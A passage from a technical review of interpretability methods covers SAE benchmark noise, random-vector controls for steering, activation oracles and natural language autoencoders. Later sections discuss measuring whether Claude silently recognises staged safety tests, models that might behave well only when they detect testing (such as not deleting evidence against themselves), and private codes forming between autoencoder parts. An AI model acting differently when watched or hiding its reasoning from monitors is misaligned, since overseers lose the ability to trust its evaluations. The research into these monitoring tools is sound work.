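| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and auto-interpretability did not detect the shuffle because they use only the encoder. RAVEL, SCR and TPP do use the decoder, and Chanin counts all three as detecting the shuffle. The evidence is clear for SCR but weaker for TPP, because the intact SAE's score of 0.046 has a standard deviation of 0.029 across the three runs. RAVEL's large drop is hard to interpret because RAVEL, unlike SCR and TPP, does not add back the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. A shuffled decoder reconstructs the activations so badly that the model may lose all information about Paris, which would explain a score well below the roughly 0.5 expected from an edit that does nothing. Fully frozen SAEs also reconstruct poorly, which may partly explain their lower causal editing scores.

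All six scores fell when the encoder was random as well, but some didn't fall far. The sparse probing score was still 0.744, so only about a third of the intact SAE's lead over guessing (0.5) depends on its trained weights. The auto-interpretability score was 0.694, slightly below the score of about 0.71 that answering "no" every time would get on SAEBench's version of the test.

### What the thresholds imply for a gap of 0.03

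Korznikov and colleagues report that trained SAEs score about 0.03 higher than partly frozen ones on two measures. On single-latent probing, the scores are 0.721 and 0.692, a gap below the threshold of 0.035. On auto-interpretability, they are 0.90 and 0.87, a gap above the threshold of 0.016. Comparing the gaps with these thresholds isn't enough to safely conclude that the probing gap is noise or that the auto-interpretability gap is real.

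The probing threshold applies to single runs on a different SAE. The same formula gives thresholds between 0.012 and 0.024 for the three other SAEs in the audit. Korznikov and colleagues also averaged over three seeds, which lowers the threshold from $3.93\,s$ to about $2.3\,s$, or 0.02 for the original SAE. (The audit gives $1.6\,s$, but its formula yields $2.3\,s$.) By that standard, the gap is too large to be scoring noise.

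However, their scores varied more between seeds than scoring noise would explain, with standard deviations of 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the frozen one, so the gap would have to be about 0.05 to be significant. Retraining an SAE can easily add this kind of variation. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each, the seed accounted for 71% of the variance in single-latent probing scores and the SAE's design for only 5%.

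The threshold of 0.016 is probably too low for the auto-interpretability gap. It assumes 1,000 latents per run, but Korznikov and colleagues used 200 latents and a single run. With a fifth of the latents, the noise should be about $\sqrt{5}$ times as large, which raises the threshold to 0.035. The broken-SAE tests also used 200 latents, and their standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.012 are consistent with this estimate. Testing each label on 100 passages instead of SAEBench's 14 should reduce the noise somewhat, so the gap is borderline.

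Experiments of this size would often miss a real difference of 0.03, so an unresolved gap doesn't show that the scores are equal. More seeds and latents would settle both cases.

### The most reliable score

sae-probes came out best. Its noise is very low, it improved steadily during training, and it separated the four SAEs in the training test better than any other score except those for reconstruction. The differences between those SAEs were five to seven times as large as its fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next, compared with about four times for ordinary single-latent probing and two for auto-interpretability. Chanin credits two design choices. Averaging over 113 datasets makes the result less dependent on any one of them, and choosing the strength of the classifier's regularisation by cross-validation makes it less sensitive to arbitrary settings.

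Even sae-probes did not separate the four similar Matryoshka SAEs well. Differences in their design explained only about a quarter of the variance in its scores for one or five latents. The benchmark also doesn't use the decoder, so the shuffled dictionary scored 0.881, the same as the intact one.

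## Steering with labelled features against steering with random vectors

The probing and labelling scores in Chanin's audit don't depend on an SAE's decoder directions, so they can't show that adding one of these directions to a model's activations has the effect its label suggests. Steering tests this directly. *Golden Gate Claude*'s talk about the bridge needed no control, because a random vector is very unlikely to make a model bring up one particular landmark. But many steering claims are vaguer, for example that a direction makes a model more emotional or less evasive, and a random vector might do that too. The usual control is to add random vectors of the same length and compare the results.

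### Matching the push

Let $\mathbf{d}$ be a labelled direction and $\mathbf{r}$ a random one, both of length 1. The researcher adds $\alpha\mathbf{d}$ to the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ in one run and $\alpha\mathbf{r}$ in another. If the added vector is at right angles to $\mathbf{x}$, as a random vector nearly always is in thousands of dimensions, it lengthens the activation vector by a factor of

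$$\sqrt{1+\frac{\alpha^2}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2}},$$

and the cosine between the old and new vectors is 1 divided by this factor.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, with $\alpha = 1{,}000$. For an activation of length 840, which is typical of the text Qwen writes, the formula predicts that steering multiplies the length by 1.55 and gives a cosine of 0.64 with the original activation. They measured 1.57 and 0.64 for one SAE latent, and 1.58 and 0.64 for 50 random vectors, so the two kinds of steering were well matched on both measures.

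It is easy to compare steering vectors of different lengths by mistake. In the same study, adding the directions of three latents together, each multiplied by 500, put philosophical words into 89% of answers about soup, car engines and flat tyres. One of the three alone, also multiplied by 500, put them into none. The three directions add up to a vector of length 1.91, so the joint push was nearly twice as strong. With a push of about the same size, the single latent put philosophical words into 56% of answers, so most of the apparent gap was due to length.

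The random vector must also be added at the same layer and token positions as the labelled feature. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steered Google's Gemma-3-4B and found little effect at layer 29, which has only five layers after it. They also found three latents that can bring back the AI assistant in the middle of a role-play, but only if the steering covers part of the user's next message. A random vector added only to the model's replies would not be a fair control for these latents.

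Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also matched random vectors on how much they changed the model's predictions for unrelated prompts. It tested contrastive steering vectors, made by subtracting average activations without a behaviour from average activations with it, at 109 combinations of settings. The average gain in the target behaviour was 0.124, while all the controls, including those matched on disruption, stayed near zero. In 72.5% of the combinations, the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of 20 random vectors of equal length.

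Researchers also have to check that the output is still coherent, and the common checks are poor. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that detectors for repeated words and very short replies flagged nothing in some conditions where word variety had fallen to about a third of normal. Another common check, which measures how well the unsteered model predicts the steered text, can favour broken text because repetition is easy to predict. One latent that made Qwen write comma-separated lists of words passed this check, while a latent that changed the model's tone failed it.

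### Random vectors that also change behaviour

Danilov and colleagues studied how a model represents its default assistant character and the characters it plays. They steered with SAE latents from three layers of Gemma and produced 72 replies per latent, in six groups of 12. A latent counted as having a stable effect if a language model judge detected the effect in at least 10 of the 12 replies in at least two groups. They then sorted the effects into types, such as a more literary style or a return to the assistant.

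They ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, with lengths drawn from those used for the real latents.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions with a stable effect | 72% | 60% | 40% |
| Of these, effect too weak or inconsistent to classify | 69% | 77% | 85% |
| SAE latents with a stable effect that was too weak or inconsistent to classify | 26% | 26% | 21% |

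More than half of the random directions (86 of 150) had a stable effect. About 21 of the 150 also had an effect clear enough to classify, such as a "melancholic" tone. A consistent change in the output is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special.

No random direction brought back the assistant, and the researchers conclude that this effect is not a by-product of a large push. The evidence for this is decent but not overwhelming, because only 15 of the 529 SAE latents with stable effects brought the assistant back. If the 86 random directions with stable effects had been as likely to do so as the latents at the same layer, there would still be about a 3% chance that none of them did. The latents also had an advantage, because the team had chosen them for being active in conversations with assistants and characters.

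A random vector can also change the behaviour under study. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning it changes the relations between characters. They used the probe's direction to steer OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, as it wrote stories. The control was one random vector of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of social events, over 100 stories per condition.

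| Vector | Medium strength | Double that strength |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, added | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Probe direction, subtracted | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random direction, added | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The probe direction outperformed the random vector at both strengths, whether added or subtracted. But about a quarter of the apparent decrease from subtracting the probe direction also occurred with the random vector, so comparing with unsteered stories overstates the effect of subtracting it and understates the effect of adding it.

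The random vector may have had this effect because any disturbance makes stories less social, or because this vector happened to point away from social events. Subtracting the vector would help distinguish the two, since the share should fall again in the first case and rise in the second. Testing several random vectors would be even better.

The same method failed on Gemma-4-31B, even though the probe predicted social events about equally well there. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, adding the probe direction at one strength lowered the share of social events by 12 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 14. Most of these stories were incoherent (22 of 30 with the direction added and 29 of 30 with it subtracted), while every story written with the random vector was coherent. Someone who had only subtracted the direction could have compared the 14-point drop with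 the coherent control stories and concluded that the label was right. The comparison with the random vector did not reveal the problem, but steering in the opposite direction and reading the stories did.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found a smaller gap between concept vectors and random directions. He built vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "ring", and had a language model judge whether steered or unsteered text was more about the concept. On texts about a narrower concept, subtracting the vector of a broader one gave a score of −0.18. Random directions gave −0.11, an effect more than half as large. The judge detected no change when Gangloff added the vector, although it easily detected a single inserted sentence about the concept (+0.33).

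However, adding the concept vector did have an effect when the text was scored with that same vector. When the model reread the steered text without steering, its activations moved further along the concept vector than they did after the inserted sentence. Scoring text with the vector used to steer it can therefore indicate success even when a reader would notice no effect.

### Random directions with a learned strength

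Most steering adds the same amount of a vector to every token. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, instead let the amount depend on the activation. At each layer, the steered activation is

$$\mathbf{x} + (\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)\,\mathbf{d},$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is a fixed direction taken from a probe, and training on ten example answers sets $\mathbf{c}$ and $b$. The team tested this on 11 tasks, such as translating without being asked to or solving programming problems in C++. As a control, they replaced $\mathbf{d}$ with a random direction or a single neuron and trained $\mathbf{c}$ and $b$ as before. The table gives the average accuracy over all the tasks for one Qwen2.5 model and three Llama 3 models, with their sizes in billions of parameters (B).

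| Direction | Strength | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 70B | Llama, 8B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a probe | Fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Random | Fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| From a probe | Learned | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Random | Learned | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |
| Single neuron | Learned | 64.0 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 47.8 |

With a fixed steering strength, probe directions easily outperform random directions and single neurons. With a learned strength, random directions and single neurons perform about as well as probe directions on six of the 11 tasks, though not on average. On Qwen, a random direction with a learned strength outperforms a probe direction with a fixed strength.

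This resembles the SAEs with a frozen decoder. The vector $\mathbf{c}$ acts as the encoder, because it determines when the method intervenes, and $\mathbf{d}$ acts as the decoder. Training $\mathbf{c}$ at every layer gives the method many parameters, and later layers will respond to almost any direction to some extent. Success on those six tasks is therefore weak evidence that $\mathbf{d}$ represents the task. Giving the random direction the same training becomes more important as a method trains more parameters alongside the direction.

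Hsu and colleagues also tested the directions as detectors, using a simple classifier that sees only how far an activation extends along the direction. Averaged over layers, the classifier was 93% to 97% accurate with probe directions and 66% to 68% accurate with random Gaussian directions, where guessing gives 50%. At the best layer for each task, random directions reached 87% to 95%, compared with 98% to 99% for probe directions. Choosing the best of many layers raises the measured accuracy of any direction, so a detector with 95% accuracy at its best layer may be no better than a random one.

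### A latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer"

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show how a latent can pass a statistical test and still have a misleading label. They asked Qwen open-ended questions such as "what fascinates you?" and practical ones about recipes and car repair. About 82% of the answers to the open-ended questions used words like "consciousness" and "existence". They then looked for SAE latents that were more active on these answers than on the others.

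To rule out luck, they shuffled the answers between the philosophical and practical groups 200 times, each time recording the largest difference in average activation between the groups for any latent. This largest difference averaged 1.43 across the shuffles, and none came close to the 31.55 found in the real data. Using the largest difference each time is a good way to account for choosing from about 32,000 latents.

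But this test involves no steering and no labels. It shows only that at least one latent is more active on philosophical answers than on recipes, which is unsurprising because the two kinds of text share so little vocabulary. The latent with a difference of 31.55 was also not used in the main steering experiments, where the top-ranked latent, labelled "philosophy of mind", had a difference of 11.87.

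Another selected latent got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers that began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label describes what the latent's direction does, adding that direction should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. The researchers tested this with questions such as "Are you sentient?", using 96 replies for each amount added. A reply counts as intact here if it has a varied vocabulary and repeats no sequence of five words.

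| Amount added | Replies with a disclaimer | Intact replies |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3% | 29% |
| −500 | 73% | 90% |
| 0 | 88% | 93% |
| +500 | 34% | 13% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Adding the direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500 the model instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". This contradicts the label, but only one reply in eight was intact at that strength. As the amount rose from −500 to 0, a range where the text was mostly fine, disclaimers became more common, consistent with the label.

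Much of the failure came from the texts used to write the label, which contained both disclaimers and introspection without showing which the latent represented. When the researchers gave the four strongest examples to two runs of Claude, both described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers. A label based on those descriptions would have predicted the contemplative replies quite well. The texts also came only from the study's own prompts, and a wider range of texts might have separated the two ideas.

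The researchers consider a similar latent in Gemma-2-2B their cleanest case, because the steered text stayed coherent. Subtracting its direction cut disclaimers from 97% to 61% of replies, and the model began to write as "we". This is weaker evidence against the label than the Qwen result, because the label would lead one to expect fewer disclaimers and only leaves out what replaces them. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents found no other coherent change of this kind, but Qwen's text usually broke down before its style could change, so the search can't show how common such cases are.

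The study used random vectors to test a different result. Subtracting three latents together (the two above and one labelled "wonder/cosmos") made Qwen put invented codes in some recipes and repair instructions. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random vectors that distorted the activations about equally. One of the two rules for detecting the codes matches a code from one of those recipes, which favours this result. On Gemma, however, the study used a general detector of broken text and found that three latents damaged 58% of practical answers, compared with 2% for random vectors.

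These directions clearly affect the models, but someone reading the labels "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos" would not expect a soup recipe full of codes. Beating random vectors shows that a direction has an unusual effect, but the label may still not describe that effect.

### Controls for the label

A label needs to be compared with other labels. Let $\Delta(\mathbf{v}, X)$ be the change in behaviour $X$ when a researcher adds the vector $\mathbf{v}$. The random control measures

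$$\Delta(\mathbf{d}_X, X) - \Delta(\mathbf{r}, X),$$

and a control for the label measures

$$\Delta(\mathbf{d}_X, X) - \Delta(\mathbf{d}_Y, X),$$

where $\mathbf{d}_Y$ is an equally long direction from a latent with a different label. Suppose that a latent labelled "legal terms" adds 20 legal words per thousand, and a random vector adds one. If a latent labelled "sports results" adds two, the label looks good. If a latent labelled "formal letters" adds 17, the first latent may really stand for formal writing. Unrelated labels test whether any latent would have had the effect, and similar labels test whether the wording is precise enough.

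As a control, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with five other sets of three latents that were active on practical answers but had no special link to philosophy, and matched the length of the combined steering vector. None of the 360 replies contained the invented codes. But the standard detector classed an average of 23% of the replies as broken, compared with 8.5% for random vectors of about the same length. SAE directions may therefore disrupt a model more than random ones do, whatever their labels, so beating random vectors alone is a fairly easy test for a latent.

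Danilov and colleagues also used other latents as a control. They measured how far steering moved Gemma's activations from its assistant character towards the characters it plays. A vector that points that way will move the activations a little without any response from the model, so the researchers estimated this part from 40 randomly chosen latents and subtracted it. For 11 latents that make text more literary, the remaining shift was 1.0 to 3.7 times the standard deviation among the random latents. Shifts at the top of that range are convincing, but those at the bottom aren't, especially since each figure comes from the layer where that latent did best. The paper's very small p-values (below one in a million at most layers) don't make the smaller shifts more convincing, because they test whether the shift is consistent across prompts, and a random latent with a small but steady effect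 could also pass that test.

It also helps to change the format of the task while keeping its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests whether steering vectors affect the meaning of an answer or only its position in the list of options. Compared with five random vectors of equal length, the steering vectors had an average standardised effect of 4.94 with the original answer format and zero with the reversed one. A researcher who used only the original format could easily have attributed the large advantage over random vectors to meaning.

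A label can correctly describe the intended effect of steering but omit other effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering with one latent often disturbs unrelated latents and can push the output in different directions in different contexts. In Jung and colleagues' stories, adding the "social" direction at the higher strength also lowered by 16 points the share of events that change a character's thoughts or feelings, and by 24 points the share that change the outside world. An event can belong to all three types, so the rise in social events did not force the other two shares to fall.

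## Text descriptions of activations

Labels describe one latent at a time. Two newer tools turn a whole activation vector into prose without using a dictionary of latents. An activation oracle answers questions about the vector, and a natural language autoencoder describes it without being given a question. In both, a language model writes the text. This model is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, and it can produce plausible text from very little information. If a vector indicates only that a passage is about Korean history, this model can add a king, a chronicle and a quotation, drawing on its training.

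### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models on about a million questions with known answers. Some questions concerned a hidden instruction, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others needed a yes or no ("Is this sentiment positive?") or asked for up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The oracle receives no text from the other model. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one its own internal vector $\mathbf{h}$ becomes

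$$\mathbf{h} + \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the activation to be explained.

An oracle could answer many such questions by reconstructing the input text from the activations, a process researchers call text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also tested whether the oracle could recover information absent from the input. They used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

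Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, collected activations in five situations. In one of them, the model replied to unrelated requests, so the text gave no clue to the word. For models fine-tuned only on a cooperative version of the game, an oracle named the word in 94% of cases, averaged over the five situations. Even if it was always right in the other four, it must have been right in at least 70% of the unrelated cases. This is good evidence that oracles can read more than the input, although such narrow fine-tuning may leave an unusually clear trace.

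The same experiment shows that an oracle can miss a concept that is present. A new oracle trained on activations from a model with a secret word succeeded on that word only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words. A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

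Oracles also tend to answer whether or not they have good evidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles that were right about the secret word in 17% to 65% of samples. The oracles' numerical confidence ratings did not predict which answers were right, and one oracle's ratings were higher on average for wrong answers. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed predicted this much better.

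### A reader with only the input text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested text inversion with a baseline language model that received the input text and the question but no activations. The six tasks included naming a country's currency and an athlete's sport. The table gives average accuracy for this baseline and for two activation readers, one trained in much the same way as an oracle and one with no extra training.

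| Model | Trained reader | Untrained reader | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no advantage, so these tasks can't show whether a reader learns anything from them beyond the input.

In a further test, Li and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented people. A reader that had not been trained on these facts scored zero on all six attributes, such as favourite food. They then trained the reader on the facts, but not the model it was reading. A faithful reader should again have scored zero, but this one averaged 0.27, compared with 0.24 when both models had been trained on the facts. Some of this may be guessing, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but the reader was clearly reporting facts that the other model had not been trained on.

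Oracles with broader training did better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5, while untrained readers recovered about 5% from the open models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still names text inversion as the main difficulty in evaluating oracles.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic, removed that requirement. One model, the verbaliser $V$, writes a description $z$ of an activation $\mathbf{h}$. A second model, the reconstructor $R$, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

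$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\mathbf{h})}\big[\lVert \mathbf{h}-R(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

The reconstructor is trained by regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same measure as explained variance for SAEs. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

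The loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, and in some early runs they turned to gibberish while the FVE rose. Training therefore begins with a warm start that fine-tunes both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model reading a given text would be thinking about. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

A reconstructor can achieve most of an autoencoder's FVE without any description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the input to Qwen3-8B. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for one of their autoencoders, so 0.64 is a more useful baseline than zero for that model.

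### Rewritten descriptions and private codes

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that humans wouldn't understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran similar tests on Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The score is

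$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat{\mathbf{h}},\mathbf{h})-c_0}{1-c_0},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the rebuilt activation and $c_0$ is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and activations they do not belong to. A mismatched pair therefore scores about 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

| Text given to the reconstructor | Score |
|---|---|
| Original description | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
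| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Words in random order | 0.32 |
| Raw input text | 0.27 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The score holds when the wording changes but falls when content is removed, and a code based on exact wording would produce the opposite pattern. This reconstructor was trained on descriptions, so its low score on raw input doesn't show that descriptions contain more than the text. Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor, which was trained on text, did much better with only 12 tokens.

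Private codes are still possible. Dingeto also trained autoencoders on small models that read template stories, where every fact is known, and private codes developed in all five runs. For a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the description placed Mia at a market with a mirror but still scored 0.94. Replacing the false word "mirror" lowered the score by 0.11, so the reconstructor was relying on that word. A reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser mostly ignored such words.

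### False claims

Training should remove false claims if they contribute nothing to reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on the right theme hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. These averages were noisy, so a claim's effect on reconstruction is a poor indicator of whether that claim is true.

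Dingeto's version of this test replaced individual claims with false alternatives. Out of 1,517 specific claims, only 1.6% to 4.2% affected the reconstruction, depending on the threshold. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected even a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the penalty to a verbaliser for getting a name or date wrong is clearly small.

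In the Anthropic paper, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about details. One description of a passage on Korean history cited a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the team recommends looking for repeated themes.

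Results for open models are worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model check descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic released. It found that the source text didn't support 76% to 93% of the claims. When the team trained autoencoders for three open models with Anthropic's method, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic's rate stayed flat. The results may differ because the open models are smaller and because Lek and colleagues count every unsupported claim, even those the text doesn't contradict.

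The descriptions also became more informative during training. Lek and colleagues asked a judge a question about a text and provided either that text's description or the description of a very similar text with a different answer. At first, the text's own description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other description did. Within a few hundred updates, the ratio was three to eleven. A description can therefore contain information about a text even if most of its claims are unsupported.

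The warm start has a lasting effect on how much of the description is true. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Claude filled the warm-start summaries with deliberately false statements. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as true, down from 7.6% for the normal one. In another version, Claude added a love of Carthage to every summary, and training removed nearly all of it within 200 steps. Training therefore removes text that doesn't help reconstruction, but false claims can remain if the reconstructor can decode them.

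Researchers have tried several ways to reduce unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues slowed their growth by training the reconstructor to model all the activations that fit a description instead of a single best guess. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training, but when they did it only for the last 50 steps, the claims became more accurate and the descriptions lost little detail.

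Dingeto changed the model under study instead. Decodability supervision trains the model alongside simple classifiers that predict chosen facts about the text from its activations, so that those facts stay readable. On Pythia-160M, this raised the share of true words in the descriptions from 6% to about 45%. A new probe also separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.82 for a control model. But the method gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list (0.66 against 0.70), and the results don't show that the model uses the chosen facts.

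### Telling a true account from a false one

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on about 95 conversations for each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and edited one or two of its claims to make false rivals. A judge then ranked the accounts using the autoencoder's description as evidence. The result is

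$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}},$$

where the floor is the judge's score with evidence shuffled between conversations. This control removes any advantage from true accounts that simply sound more likely.

On false accounts, the judge gained 12% from the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% from the transcript. The descriptions helped much more in identifying which conversation an account belonged to, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. Qwen's descriptions worked no worse with an outside reconstructor, so a private code shared with the original reconstructor doesn't explain the failure on false accounts. An activation oracle did only slightly better, with a gain of 19%.

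The transcript is naturally the better source when it contains the answer. Descriptions would be more valuable for facts about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested a similar use by having a language model predict whether edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour, with or without access to an oracle, an autoencoder or SAE labels. Bazzani and Mossing report that none of these tools improved the predictions over the transcript alone.

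Other results are more favourable. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's age or native language, or the period of a book. For nearly all 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document. Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much of this information directly from the text, but the descriptions contained information that Qwen could not report when asked. Some of this advantage may come from the warm-start summaries, which a stronger model wrote. Training Qwen to write the same summaries from the text alone would show how much.

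*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids text inversion by using vectors that no text produced. It combines the activations of three words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checks whether the description mentions the word that completes the analogy. At the best position, 80% to 87% of descriptions mentioned it. Further checks indicated that the word did not come from associations with the three inputs.

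### Measured test awareness and real user traffic

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of their descriptions referred to a test. The automatic grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

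For comparison, the same measurement on real traffic flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

Real traffic is a valuable control, but 50 transcripts give only a rough noise level. Two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The rule is also sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of flagged transcripts would be

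$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 4.9\%.$$

The text was about evaluations in both false alarms, which also suggests how the measure can fail. Some descriptions counted as test-aware name a benchmark, such as one that mentions a "GPQA-style question". The verbaliser is a copy of Claude and may identify the benchmark from the gist of the activation, even if the original model was not treating the question as a test.

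The team therefore also changed the activations and the prompts. Steering towards a representation of being tested increased measured awareness on all six evaluations, and steering away reduced it. The prompts stayed the same during steering, so this is good evidence that the descriptions depend on the activations. The reductions are more informative than the increases, which may show only that the verbaliser can detect a concept the researchers inserted. When the team made the prompts more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations in that test, though some differences were within the noise. The paper compares steering against a random vector in a separate experiment on rewards, and the same comparison would be useful here.

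An oracle can answer the question about testing directly, but its answer may depend on the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rephrasing a question could shift their oracles' scores by ten percentage points. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) controls for the order of the options by asking about "evaluation or deployment" both ways round and averaging the results.

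### Controls that are still missing

No published study appears to have scored an autoencoder's descriptions of random vectors. Such a study should use vectors with the same length and covariance as real activations, and count the specific claims and signs of test awareness in the descriptions. Dingeto's stories give some idea of what to expect. Some facts in them came only after the point where the activation was taken, so the activation could not contain them. The verbaliser's descriptions still included claims about these facts, which were correct no more often than chance.

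No one seems to have trained a text autoencoder on the activations of an untrained network, either. The verbaliser could still be a trained language model, so that only the network under study changes. Heap and colleagues showed with SAEs that random layers preserve much of the information about which tokens are present, so the FVE might be high. If it reached 0.7, a similar score for a trained network would not be evidence that the descriptions reflect anything the network learned.

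The closest thing to a null control in Anthropic's training procedure is a comparison between verbalisers trained on correct summaries and verbalisers trained on randomised ones. Anthropic used this comparison only to choose how strongly to insert the activation into the verbaliser's prompt.

Measurements of test awareness also need an input-only baseline. A copy of Claude could write descriptions from the transcript up to each of the 50 tokens, without the activation, and the same grader could score them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full input would probably do well on five of their other evaluations. If this baseline also flagged the same transcripts as test-aware, the flags would show that the transcripts look like tests, but not that Claude had noticed.

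## Feature evidence in safety assessments

Before releasing a model, developers test it in staged scenarios that give it a chance to misbehave, such as an office where it could delete evidence against itself. The model might behave well only because it recognises that the scenario is staged. Anthropic has therefore used SAE latents and other directions to suppress this recognition and see how the model then behaves. These are steering experiments like those in the previous sections, but their results inform decisions about whether a model is safe to release.

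### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

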